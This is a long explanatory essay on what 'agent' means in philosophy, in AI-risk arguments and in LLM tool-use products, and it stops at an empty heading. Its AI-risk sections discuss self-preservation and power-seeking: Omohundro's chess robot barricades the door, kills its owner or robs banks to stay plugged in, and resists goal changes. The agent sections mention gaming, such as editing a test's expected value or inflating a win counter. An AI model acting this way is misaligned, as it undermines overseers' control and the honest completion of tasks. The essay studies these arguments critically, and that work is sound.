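O'Brien does not require moral reflection for intentional agency. She compares a cat that stops stalking a pigeon when a large dog appears with a hungry child who leaves an apple alone because it belongs to a friend. The child treats the friend's ownership as a reason and makes a decision, while the cat, as O'Brien describes it, simply becomes afraid and retreats. She thinks both can usefully be classed as intentional agents, and that those able to recognise reasons form a narrower group within that class.

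### Agency without beliefs or desires

Other philosophers think that an agent doesn't need beliefs and desires. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts from a loose description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. The paper derives three conditions for minimal agency from this description.

The first condition is individuality. A system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, as a cell does by producing its own membrane. A desk, a lamp and a computer don't do this. They make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.

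The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system must be an active source of its interaction with its environment. This doesn't require much energy. A gliding bird, for example, lets the wind carry it and steers with tiny movements. Nor does it require constant control. The physics of diving off a cliff is nearly the same as that of falling off it for most of the way down, but the diver used their muscles to start the fall.

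The third condition is normativity. The system must regulate its activity by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature, but a bacterium can fail to reach food. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
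| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These judgments of agency apply to particular interactions. The person with the tremor is an agent when they pick up a cup, and the kitten is an agent when it crawls towards its mother.

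In the full definition, an agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, so that any of them would run down in isolation. The agent's norms come from the conditions the network needs to keep going. The agent acts when it changes how it interacts with its environment in a way that helps keep some of its processes going. The definition doesn't require the bacterium to represent food or want it.

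Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could be an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency to require a metabolism, and concludes that artificial systems aren't capable of even minimal agency. Barandiaran and colleagues, however, state that living organisation is sufficient but not necessary for agency. They allow that the processes underlying agency could be patterns of brain activity or social habits, so an artificial agent is possible in principle.

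To count as an agent, a machine would still have to sustain itself in some sense, which is hard for today's machines. Barandiaran and colleagues complain that people usually call a robot an agent because its parts hold together and an observer finds its performance useful. The performance measure in Russell and Norvig's textbook is likewise a norm that comes from an observer rather than from the machine itself.

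Some philosophers explain much of human action without mental representations too. A jazz musician improvises and a driver changes gear without stopping to reason, and it seems clumsy to credit them with a separate belief for every movement. Defenders of the standard theory reply that it never required conscious reasoning, and that skilled movements usually serve some longer-term goal, as changing gear serves the driver's plan to get home. Plans for next year seem hard to explain without representations of some kind.

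### When does something have beliefs and desires?

If agency does require beliefs and desires, we need a way to tell what has them. According to Daniel Dennett, it is appropriate to ascribe them to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He calls treating a system this way the intentional stance. For example, we can often predict a chess program's moves by asking what a player who wanted to win would do. On Dennett's view, this is a good reason to say that the program wants to win, so a machine could be an intentional agent.

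Most defenders of the standard theory are realists. They hold that a system has beliefs and desires only if it has internal states that represent the right things, and that successful prediction of its behavior isn't enough. The system must also be able to combine those states, so that a goal and a belief about how to reach it work together like premises in reasoning. It is far from obvious that artificial systems have such states.

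The two views differ on the corridor example from the previous section. The description "it wants to get out" predicts the behavior of both the two-line table and a program that represents the exit and plans a route to it. A realist would say that only the planner has anything like a desire. Someone who follows Dennett might treat the two alike at first, but if the exit moved, the description would no longer predict the table's behavior, because the table would keep sending the program right. Testing both in more situations therefore brings the two views closer together. They would still differ on a table big enough to cover every test, which would predictably reach the exit without representing it.

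Realists have good reason to be cautious about the intentional stance. People readily describe even animated shapes as wanting and intending things, so the ease with which we describe a system this way is weak evidence that it has wants or intentions.

Philosophers disagree about which states count as beliefs and desires. Davidson thought that beliefs require language and that only humans therefore have them. Others ascribe beliefs to any animal whenever beliefs best explain its behaviour, though it can be hard to tell when they do. Kim Sterelny has argued that we can sometimes explain an animal's behaviour equally well with a drive, a simpler mechanism that represents nothing, instead of a desire.

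The causal theorist Fred Dretske gave learning a special role. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that a belief explains behaviour when an internal state has come to cause a movement because of what that state indicates. Suppose a rat learns to press a bar when a light comes on. Training has connected a state of its brain to the movement because that state indicates the light. A thermostat's metal strip also indicates the temperature and switches the heating on or off, but an engineer made that connection. What the strip indicates therefore explains the engineer's choice, not anything the thermostat learned. On this account, a system's history matters as well as its present workings. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has since asked whether reinforcement learning can give artificial systems goals of their own.

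### Agency by degrees

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, add a position that doesn't draw a single line between agents and everything else. They describe a system's agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

- representing its environment, its own state and its options;
- having or acquiring goals, and using its resources to pursue them;
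- assigning expected values to its options;
- selecting and starting behaviour on that basis;
- planning and monitoring itself;
- learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened;
- doing all this more or less independently.

A sponge larva swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on a reef to settle, though it can't plan. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room and switch itself on when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we keep in mind the limits of what each can do. They contrast both with a grain of sand in a current, which may follow a similar path but doesn't organise anything around a task.

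This is a useful way to compare systems, and Leonard Dung has also proposed a graded account. But a profile that rates the vacuum cleaner's agency as "low" leaves older questions open, including the realist's question of whether its map and dust threshold amount to a belief and a desire.

Chai and Railton also take a milder view than O'Brien of goals set from outside. They observe that people still set most of the goals of current AI systems, as when a passenger gives a driverless car its destination. The car can still have considerable agency in how it gets there. But they don't think agency in general requires someone else to set the goals, since humans and other animals revise even their final aims.

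### What each account asks of a machine

A writer who states that "philosophers say agents have intentions" is reporting one position among several. The accounts would require different things of a machine:

- The standard conception: it does at least some things intentionally. How it manages this is left to a further theory.
- The standard theory: it has states that work as beliefs, desires or intentions, and these cause its behaviour in the right way.
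- Frankfurt's account of persons: it also has desires about which of its desires should move it.
- Bratman's account of self-government: it has lasting plans, and policies about which of its desires to treat as reasons.
- Minimal agency: it keeps itself going as a distinct system and regulates its dealings with its surroundings by norms that come from this. It needs no beliefs, desires or intentions.
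- Dretske's account: its own learning has given internal states control of its behaviour because of what they indicate.
- Dennett's intentional stance: people can predict its behaviour successfully by ascribing beliefs and desires to it.
- Chai and Railton's profile: it has some of the seven capacities to some degree, and more of them make it more of an agent.

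## The agent in arguments about AI risk

Writers on AI risk want to predict what a very capable machine would do, including in situations its makers never tested. They call such a machine an agent because they expect it to plan and act towards some outcome. Their arguments rely on that expectation much more than on any philosophical theory of action, which would explain what separates the things we do from the things that happen to us.

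### The chess robot

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", including drives to improve themselves, protect their goals, avoid being harmed and acquire resources. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

Omohundro's usual example is a robot that plays chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives the robot a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, which rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. If it believes the roboticist will keep trying, it has a reason to kill him, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It also has a reason to rob banks, because money would buy chess books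 and tutors. It would resist an upgrade that made it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, keeping the same goals and acquiring resources, would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom was wary of calling these aims "drives" because the word suggests an urge like those people feel. For example, we wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, even though doing so helps with almost any other goal they have.

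For self-preservation, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The system has a final goal that concerns what happens in the future.
2. In many situations, the system is more likely to achieve that goal if it is still running later.
3. The system can work this out.
4. It chooses actions by how far they advance the goal, and nothing else it values outweighs the advantage of staying on.
5. So in many situations it will act to stay on.

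Suppose the robot expects to win ten games tomorrow if it is running, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the roboticist will unplug it tonight. If it does nothing, it expects five wins. Barricading the door would reduce the chance of unplugging to 10%, but would take time in which it could have won one game. It would then expect 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 wins, so a robot that maximizes expected wins barricades the door.

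Suppose the robot values only the game in progress, which ends in ten minutes. It then has no reason to barricade the door. If it values tomorrow's games but doesn't know that unplugging would stop it from playing, it expects ten wins without a barricade and nine with one, so it again leaves the door alone. If its designers subtract 100 for obstructing a person, the barricade scores −92. The robot acts to stay on only if its goal extends far enough into the future, it knows that unplugging would stop it from playing, and its goal contains nothing that outweighs the extra wins.

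Bostrom adds his own qualifications. An agent might change its final goal to make a promise credible, or drop part of the goal because storing it takes too many resources. It might have little use for more intelligence if it has access to reliable expert advice. On the other hand, an agent with a limited goal can still have large effects. One built to make exactly 32 paperclips, and to maximise its chance of having done so, could keep acquiring resources to recount them if doing so had no downside for it.

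Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which a system could use to count grains of sand. The thesis answers the objection that a machine clever enough to outwit a roboticist would see that it is pointless to kill for chess. But it concerns only what is logically possible, so it gives no reason to think that any particular system will have a final goal at all.

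### Two machines that "want to win at chess"

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The system can be built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. The argument therefore assumes a system that pursues a goal and works out what it would do. But Omohundro also applies the argument to almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, including all those that speakers had discussed at the conference. That requires the further premise that such systems pursue goals in his sense, which a definition can't establish.

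This step is easy to miss in the chess example because "its goal is to win at chess" describes two very different machines. An ordinary chess program searches through positions that legal moves could lead to, and picks the move that leads to the best ones. Those positions contain only pieces and squares, not roboticists or power sockets, so searching more deeply finds better chess moves but never a plan to barricade a door. Omohundro's robot has a model of the world that includes its plug, its owner and the nearest bank, and it ranks possible futures by how many games it wins in them. Improving the ordinary program until it beat every human player would not bring it any closer to being that robot.

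Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) interpreted Omohundro as arguing that AI systems "of the kind we already have" seek goals that justify any means. That interpretation is a little unfair, since his abstract is about sufficiently advanced systems, but his remark about the systems at the conference gave grounds for it.

Omohundro does explain how a system might get from one condition to the other. Engineers may at first leave a system's goals implicit in an algorithm. A system that can predict the effects of its actions would predict that its later versions will modify themselves, and would make its goals explicit so that those versions keep serving them. But a system that reasons like this already models its own future and acts to influence that future, unlike the ordinary chess program.

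What the goal is about also matters. A chess robot will probably store its number of wins in a register in its memory. Omohundro points out that a robot whose goal is to maximize this number could increase it directly and stop playing, while a robot whose goal is to win actual games would have no reason to. A designer who scored both robots by reading the register during ordinary play couldn't tell them apart.

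### More explicit conditions

Later writers specified more carefully which systems the argument applies to. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) distinguishes an agent's design objectives, which its makers or evolution selected it to do well at, from the agent's own goals. Ngo thinks programs such as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which learned to play video games by reinforcement learning, probably became good at their design objectives without understanding them.

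Instrumental convergence leads to a dangerous pursuit of power, in Ngo's view, only if an agent's final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from power, and if it pursues power even when that leads to extreme outcomes. He breaks this kind of agency down into six traits:

| Trait | A system that has it | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | understands that it is part of the world and affects it | has a detailed model of physics that leaves out the system itself |
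| Planning | considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | considers only plans of a fixed form, such as solving one subproblem and then the next |
| Consequentialism | picks a plan by the value of its outcomes | follows rules about actions, whatever their results |
| Scale | takes account of effects that are distant or far in the future | responds only to small, local effects |
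| Coherence | works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | has parts that pull in different directions |
| Flexibility | changes its plan as circumstances change | carries out a plan but can't rethink it |

Each trait comes in degrees, and Ngo doesn't claim that the list is complete. A calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigator is slightly consequentialist, since it routes drivers around traffic jams. Ngo compares some highly capable AI systems to the human visual system, which does very useful processing without itself being particularly goal-directed.

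Even a system with all six traits needn't seek power, because its goal might be to remain subordinate to people. A system that lacks many of the traits might still seek power for its own sake, or people might give power to a system that never sought it. Ngo mostly sets aside this last possibility because it doesn't depend on the system having goals.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses three conditions:

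- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion or military strategy.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment.

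A program that plans delivery routes might meet the second condition, since it models roads and compares routes, but its model doesn't represent what would happen if the program took control of the company. Carlsmith's argument is about systems that meet all three conditions.

Such a system isn't dangerous by definition. Carlsmith argues in six steps that these systems could cause an existential catastrophe: (1) by 2070, people will be able to build them; (2) people will also have strong incentives to do so by then; (3) it will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use; (4) some of those in use will seek power in ways that do great damage; (5) this will grow until nearly all of humanity permanently loses control; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term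 potential. In 2021 he estimated the chance that all six are true at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Being an agent doesn't guarantee that a system will seek power, so Carlsmith argues for that claim separately, based on how a system's objectives can go wrong.

Carlsmith contrasts an agent of this kind with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid the clean-up. An agent whose plans depend on keeping power might notice people's efforts to stop it and work around them.

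### What defines a goal-pursuer

Omohundro, Bostrom, Ngo and Carlsmith put their conditions differently, but between them they describe a goal-pursuer with five properties:

- Outcomes: it selects actions for what they will bring about.
- A model of its situation: it can predict the effects of its actions, including effects on itself and on people who might help or obstruct it.
- Planning: it compares possible courses of action and chooses between them by their predicted outcomes.
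- Wide scope: the outcomes it favours extend well beyond the task in front of it.
- Persistence: it works towards the same outcomes in many different situations, and looks for another route when something blocks the first.

These five properties are separate from capability. A system could have all five and plan so badly that nobody needs to worry about it, while a very strong chess program may have hardly any of them.

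These properties only partly overlap with what philosophers ask for. The chess robot fails three of their requirements, though this would not make it any safer to unplug. It has one fixed aim and doesn't evaluate whether it should have that aim, so it isn't a person in Frankfurt's sense. It has lasting plans but no policies about which of its motives to act on, so it doesn't govern itself in Bratman's sense. Its aim comes directly from its designer, whereas O'Brien requires an intentional agent to have some independence from the desires its designer gave it.

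The standard theory of action comes closer, because it requires states that represent goals and guide behaviour. Bostrom requires slightly less. He writes that a set of motivations may need to be properly connected to the agent's decision-making, but that a highly intelligent system might be so alien that it had nothing clearly corresponding to human beliefs and desires. A realist about beliefs and desires could deny that such a system acts intentionally and still expect it to try to prevent interference.

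The argument also does not require an AI system to be conscious or responsible for its actions. The robot would be just as likely to rob a bank if no court could blame it. Carlsmith thinks that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems might deserve moral concern, but he treats this as a separate question.

In other respects a goal-pursuer has to do more than an intentional agent. For O'Brien, a cat that stalks a pigeon and stops when a dog appears is an intentional agent. But the cat doesn't plan for next year or understand how power over people would help it catch pigeons. Most of what people do in a day is intentional and similarly limited in scope.

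Minimal agency differs more sharply from agency in Bostrom's argument. For Barandiaran and colleagues, a bacterium's norms come from the conditions it needs to keep itself going. Bostrom's agent starts with a goal and has a reason to survive only because surviving helps it achieve that goal. This reason can be weaker than its reason to protect the goal. For example, a program that can copy itself may lose little if someone deletes one copy, provided the others have the same goal.

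### Exploiting a system that trades in circles

All of this describes what goal-pursuers would do, but leaves open whether capable AI systems will pursue goals. One argument that they will starts from the fact that people can exploit a system with inconsistent preferences.

Suppose a trading program prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay one dollar each time to swap what it has for what it prefers. It starts with A and $10:

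| Trade | The program gives | It receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | B | $9 |
| 2 | B and $1 | C | $8 |
| 3 | C and $1 | A | $7 |

It now has A again and is three dollars poorer. A seller can repeat the cycle until its money runs out after ten trades. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. No fixed dollar values for A, B and C could produce this behaviour. B would have to be worth at least a dollar more than A, C at least a dollar more than B, and A at least a dollar more than C, so A would have to be worth at least three dollars more than itself.

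Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving in circles. In his 2008 talk he claimed more generally that any agent that doesn't behave as if it maximises expected utility is open to exploitation, by which he meant losing resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. Rivals that profit from such weaknesses push an agent to remove them. He expected a self-improving AI to go further and look for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, as long as fixing them didn't take too many resources.

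Omohundro was describing systems that already had goals. Other people have taken the reasoning further, to argue that capable systems will have goals in the first place:

1. A system that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility is open to exploitation.
2. Capable systems won't be open to exploitation.
3. So capable systems will act as if they maximise expected utility.
4. A system that acts as if it maximises expected utility pursues goals.
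5. So capable systems will pursue goals.

The claim that capable systems won't be exploitable depends on who is around to exploit them. Bostrom notes that an agent with incoherent beliefs may lose little if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker or has a policy of never betting, and that making its beliefs coherent takes effort. He was writing about beliefs, but the same applies to our trading program's circular preferences, which cost it nothing extra if nobody offers it the third trade.

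### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the step from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out his reasoning before replying to it. Take any behaviour at all, such as a robot that lies on the ground and twitches. We can write a utility function that looks at everything that has happened so far, gives 1 if the robot does whatever it would in fact do next, and gives 0 for anything else. In symbols, if h is the history so far and a is an action,

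U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score. This method closely resembles the one from reinforcement learning that made walking into a wall forever the best policy in the corridor example.

It works just as well for the trading program. The program gains 1 unit of this utility from each one-dollar trade, so after three trades it has the maximum of 3, and by this measure refusing a trade would have been a mistake. The three dollars are a loss only if we assume that the program values only what it owns and how much money it has left. Grace gives the more familiar case of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They end up where they started with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has exploited them, because they wanted to spend time in Paris.

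"Utility maximiser" therefore has an empty sense and a substantive one. In the empty sense, a system's behaviour maximises some function over whole histories, which is true of every system. In the substantive sense, its behaviour maximises a fairly simple function of outcomes, such as money or games won, across many situations. The argument looks sound only if the phrase switches from the empty sense to the substantive one partway through. In the empty sense, capable systems do maximise expected utility, but so does the twitching robot, so maximising utility doesn't show that a system pursues goals. In the substantive sense, we can reasonably infer that a utility maximiser pursues goals, but avoiding exploitation doesn't show that a system is one. A seller can't leave the twitching robot worse off by its own preferences, yet the robot isn't working towards money or anything similar.

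AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that coherence is logically consistent with any behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

Shah accepted that people might well build goal-directed systems for other reasons, and a defender of the argument can use some of those reasons to fill the gap. For example, a developer might score our trading program by its bank balance at the end of each day. Trading in a circle lowers the score by three dollars, so training will tend to remove that behavior. This gives us good reason to expect the program to stop losing money, but it depends on how the developer scores the program, and the theorem about utility adds very little. The finished program might have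 learned only a simple rule, such as never buying back something it has sold. That rule would protect it from the money pump without giving it any goal beyond the next trade.

### Preferences with gaps

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to an earlier step, the claim that a system must act as if it maximises expected utility to avoid exploitation. The money pump in the table works only against a system with circular preferences. Expected utility theory also requires completeness, which means that for any two options, the system either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley argues that a system can violate this requirement without exposing itself to sure losses.

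An assistant that books holidays might have no preference between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains. It might prefer the seaside week with an extra $50 of spending money to the seaside week without it, but still have no preference between the seaside week with the $50 and the mountain week. The assistant isn't indifferent between the two original weeks, because if it valued them equally, the extra $50 would make it prefer the seaside. No single number for the mountain week can represent these preferences, since it would have to equal the number for the seaside week both with the $50 and without it.

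Someone could exploit the assistant if it accepted every swap it had no objection to. It would start with the seaside week and $50, swap them for the mountain week, and then swap that for the seaside week alone, losing $50. It can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. Under that rule, it refuses the second swap and keeps the mountain week, which isn't worse than what it started with.

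In that sequence of trades, the assistant behaves as if it ranks the mountains above the sea. But it could just as readily have kept the seaside week at the beginning, so its behaviour doesn't reveal one fixed ranking that it applies to every choice. In later work, Thornley has proposed making deliberate use of such gaps in preference. Unlike the chess robot, a system with no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time would have no reason to give anything up to stay on.

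The philosopher Adam Bales also examined the argument from exploitation in 2023. He concluded that even if we expect advanced AI to avoid exploitation, it doesn't follow that the AI will act as if it maximises expected utility.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but thinks Shah's objection leaves out how coherence could affect real systems. The objection is about what follows logically, but to predict what AI will be like, we need to know what is likely, and coherence could make some behaviour more probable without ruling anything out.

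Grace also argues that coherence depends on what happens inside a system as well as on how it behaves. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit there. The other couple are stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. We would expect only the second couple to resolve their disagreement and drive off. Similarly, an observer could describe a twitching robot as wanting exactly those twitches. But if the robot's actual preferences conflict with one another, and it can notice and correct this, its behaviour is likely to change.

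In her more realistic example, an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership, which adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership whose one added benefit they can't use. Perhaps the program simply prefers to agree with salespeople. But if it prefers its user to have both a good membership and money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, its own preferences give it a reason to change. Its developers also have a reason to fix it, and a competing program that wastes less money has an advantage.

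Grace expects such corrections to leave a system mostly unchanged but less conflicted. A creature that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated passion, such as riding dolphins. It then wastes less, as a company does when it stops switching between three chief executives with opposing plans, and so moves the world more effectively towards what it prefers. She thinks this process would very rarely produce something like the twitching robot. On this view, coherence pushes systems towards pursuing goals and, at least weakly, towards being dangerous.

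She says nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and in hundreds of thousands of years it hasn't made humans coherent, since people still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox. She isn't sure that a genuinely incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to become coherent. And if a system only tends to behave in certain ways and has nothing like preferences, it isn't obvious that coherence arguments apply to it, although its makers or competitors may still put similar pressure on it.

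Grace's reply is convincing for systems that already have something like preferences about ordinary things such as money. It explains how a system that pursues its goals inconsistently might come to pursue them more effectively. The two-line table from the corridor example has no conflicting preferences to resolve, so the pressure can't change it.

Coherence is also only one of Ngo's six traits. The instrumental-convergence argument requires wide scope too, and a system's preferences don't widen in scope just because they become more consistent. Once the assistant program has sorted out its preferences about gym memberships, it may buy them efficiently for years without any aim beyond its user's weekly budget.

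The case for AI risk doesn't have to depend on the money pump. Carlsmith deliberately avoids relying on utility maximisation and instead argues that people will have strong incentives to build systems that plan and understand their situation. Ngo also expects economic pressure to favour such systems, because the broader an AI's task, the more useful it is for the AI to work out methods it wasn't specifically trained to use.

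## The agent as a product that uses tools

Companies now sell products they call agents, which work out some of their own methods. For example, a programmer can ask one to repair a failing test without saying which file is at fault, and it will search the code, change a line and run the test again. *Building effective agents*, a guide by two engineers at Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes agents as typically just language models that use tools in a loop and respond to feedback from their environment.

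### The loop, and one repair

Here is a minimal version:

```
history = instructions + tool descriptions + task
repeat at most 50 times:
    output = model(history)
    add output to history
    if output is a final answer:
        show it to the user and stop
    result = run_tool(output)
    add result to history
tell the user that the steps ran out
```

The model appears only in the third line. The rest is the scaffold, which is ordinary code. A language model produces text, so it can't open a file or run a program by itself. Developers train it to write requests in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as `read_file("shipping.py")`. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the history. The model then runs again on the longer text. Its parameters stay the same throughout. Only the history and whatever the tools have changed carry over from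 one run of the model to the next.

Suppose an online shop should ship orders of £50 or more for free, but its code charges £4 on an order of exactly £50. A programmer gives a coding agent the task "test_free_shipping fails; fix the bug and leave the test alone". The repair might go like this:

| Step | What the model outputs | What the scaffold adds to the history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call to run the tests | 11 passed, 1 failed: expected a charge of 0 for an order of 50, got 4 |
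| 2 | A call to read shipping.py | The text of the file, including "if total > 50: return 0" |
| 3 | A call to replace ">" with ">=" in that line | Confirmation that the file has changed |
| 4 | A call to run the tests again | 12 passed |
| 5 | A final answer that explains the change | Nothing, because the loop stops |

Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. By step 2, the history contains an error message about shipping charges, so a request for the shipping code is a likely continuation. If that code had read its threshold from a settings file, a good model would probably have output a request for that file next.

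A programmer could also automate the repair with a fixed pipeline that runs the tests, sends the error message and shipping.py to a model, replaces the file with the model's output, and runs the tests again. Anthropic calls a system like this a workflow, because predefined code determines the order of the steps. In an agent, the model directs the process and its own use of tools. The pipeline is cheaper and more predictable, but it fails if the bug is in the settings file. Anthropic advises using the simplest system that does the job, which is often a single call to a model.

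One reason for this caution is that errors can compound. If each step independently had a 98% chance of being right, a fifty-step job would be completed without error only about 36% of the time. Real agents do better than this when they can notice a mistake, for example by reading a failed test. This is partly why Anthropic considers programming well suited to them, though it still wants people to review the code.

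An agent's performance also depends on its tools. When Anthropic's engineers built a coding agent, the model kept making mistakes with relative file paths after the agent moved to a different folder. A relative path gives a file's location starting from the current folder. The engineers changed the tool to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped. They report spending more time on the tools than on the overall prompt.

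### Where the goal is

The programmer Simon Willison collects definitions of "agent", and once gathered 211 on Twitter. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on this one: an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Our pseudocode has no line for a goal, but Willison explains that "to achieve a goal" reflects the loop's stopping condition. This is a modest requirement, which simple devices such as electric kettles also meet.

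We would naturally say the goal of the repair is a shop that charges correctly, and that goal depends mainly on the prompt. If the prompt were "translate the comments into French" instead, the same model in the same scaffold would do something quite different.

The goal also depends on tendencies the model acquired in training. A model that has only been pretrained might continue the prompt with three more bug reports, whereas later training makes it likely to keep calling tools until it has dealt with the request. Training also affects what the model does when the request leaves something out. If the programmer hadn't said to leave the test alone, the model could have got twelve passes by changing the expected charge in the test from 0 to 4. Two models with the same prompt and tools may differ in whether they do this.

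A prompt that looks clear can still be ambiguous. In a letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person. The user meant only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes those that fit either. If the mailbox holds 600 emails from the last month and 200 from that person, with 25 in both groups, the agent deletes 775 emails instead of 25.

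The prompt needn't come from a person. Willison considered adding "set by a user" to his definition but decided against it, because in some products one model sets tasks for others. His collection *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”* describes one example, Anthropic's research tool, in which a lead agent plans a search and starts several sub-agents, each with its own history. The lead agent has to give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on the task. Early versions sometimes started fifty sub-agents for a simple question.

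The prompt therefore represents a goal to anyone who reads it. The standard theory of action requires that a state inside the model also represent that goal and guide what the model does, and we can't tell from the loop whether the model has such a state.

### The same product in reinforcement-learning terms

The parts of the loop correspond closely to those of a reinforcement-learning problem:

| Reinforcement learning | The coding agent |
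|---|---|
| Policy | The model, which gives probabilities for its next output in view of the history |
| Action | A tool call or a final answer |
| State of the environment | The files, the test suite and anything else the tools can reach |
| Observation | The result of a tool call |
| Transition | What changes when the scaffold runs the tool |
| End of an episode | A final answer or the step limit |
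| Reward | Nothing |

The last row is empty because the product doesn't need a reward to run. The model reads "12 passed" as text, just as it reads the contents of shipping.py. Although this output may look like a reward, no part of the loop turns it into a score or uses it to adjust the model.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of LLM agents, give a formal version of the loop. They write an agent system as

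A = ⟨S, O, M, T, π⟩

where S is the set of states, O the observations, M the agent's memory, T the tools or actions and π the policy. At each step the system receives an observation, updates its memory, produces some written reasoning and then selects an action on the basis of that reasoning. They place all this inside a partially observable Markov decision process, a version of the MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. Such a process normally includes a reward, but their definition of the agent has none.

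We could add a reward, such as 1 if the shop's tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise, to measure how good the model's policy is. As with the two-line table in the corridor, adding a reward wouldn't change the behaviour.

Arunkumar and colleagues also contrast LLM agents, which keep a changing memory, with "stateless" reinforcement-learning agents. The contrast is too sweeping, since researchers often give RL agents a memory when the agents can't observe everything. Sutton's common model of a decision-maker includes a component that summarises what has happened so far.

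The word "agent" covers less in reinforcement learning than in AI products. A model normally can't rewrite its scaffold, so under Sutton and Barto's rule the scaffold is part of the environment and the agent is the model alone. In AI products, the agent is the model and scaffold together. "The agent got better at long paths" might therefore mean that the developer retrained the model or that an engineer edited one tool.

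### How the usage spread

In October 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, a way of prompting a language model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as searching Wikipedia. They took the word "agent" and most of the vocabulary that goes with it from reinforcement learning, describing an agent that receives observations and selects actions by a policy. But in their main experiments they gave an existing model a few worked examples in its prompt, rather than training it with rewards.

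AutoGPT brought the idea to a much larger audience in the spring of 2023. This open-source program took a goal in plain English, had OpenAI's GPT-4 break it into subtasks, and ran the model in a loop to work through them. It often got stuck, but it made "AI agent" a familiar phrase among programmers.

People then argued about which systems were real agents. In 2024 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng promoted the adjective "agentic", partly to avoid this argument, since a system can be more or less agentic. OneOffTech's *AI Agents and agentic systems* reports that Ng pointed to a gray zone between prompting a model once, which clearly isn't an agent, and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps on its own. By the end of that year Anthropic was using "agentic systems" for both workflows and agents.

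*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that more than twice as many papers mentioned "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in the previous five years combined.

### What companies mean by "agent"

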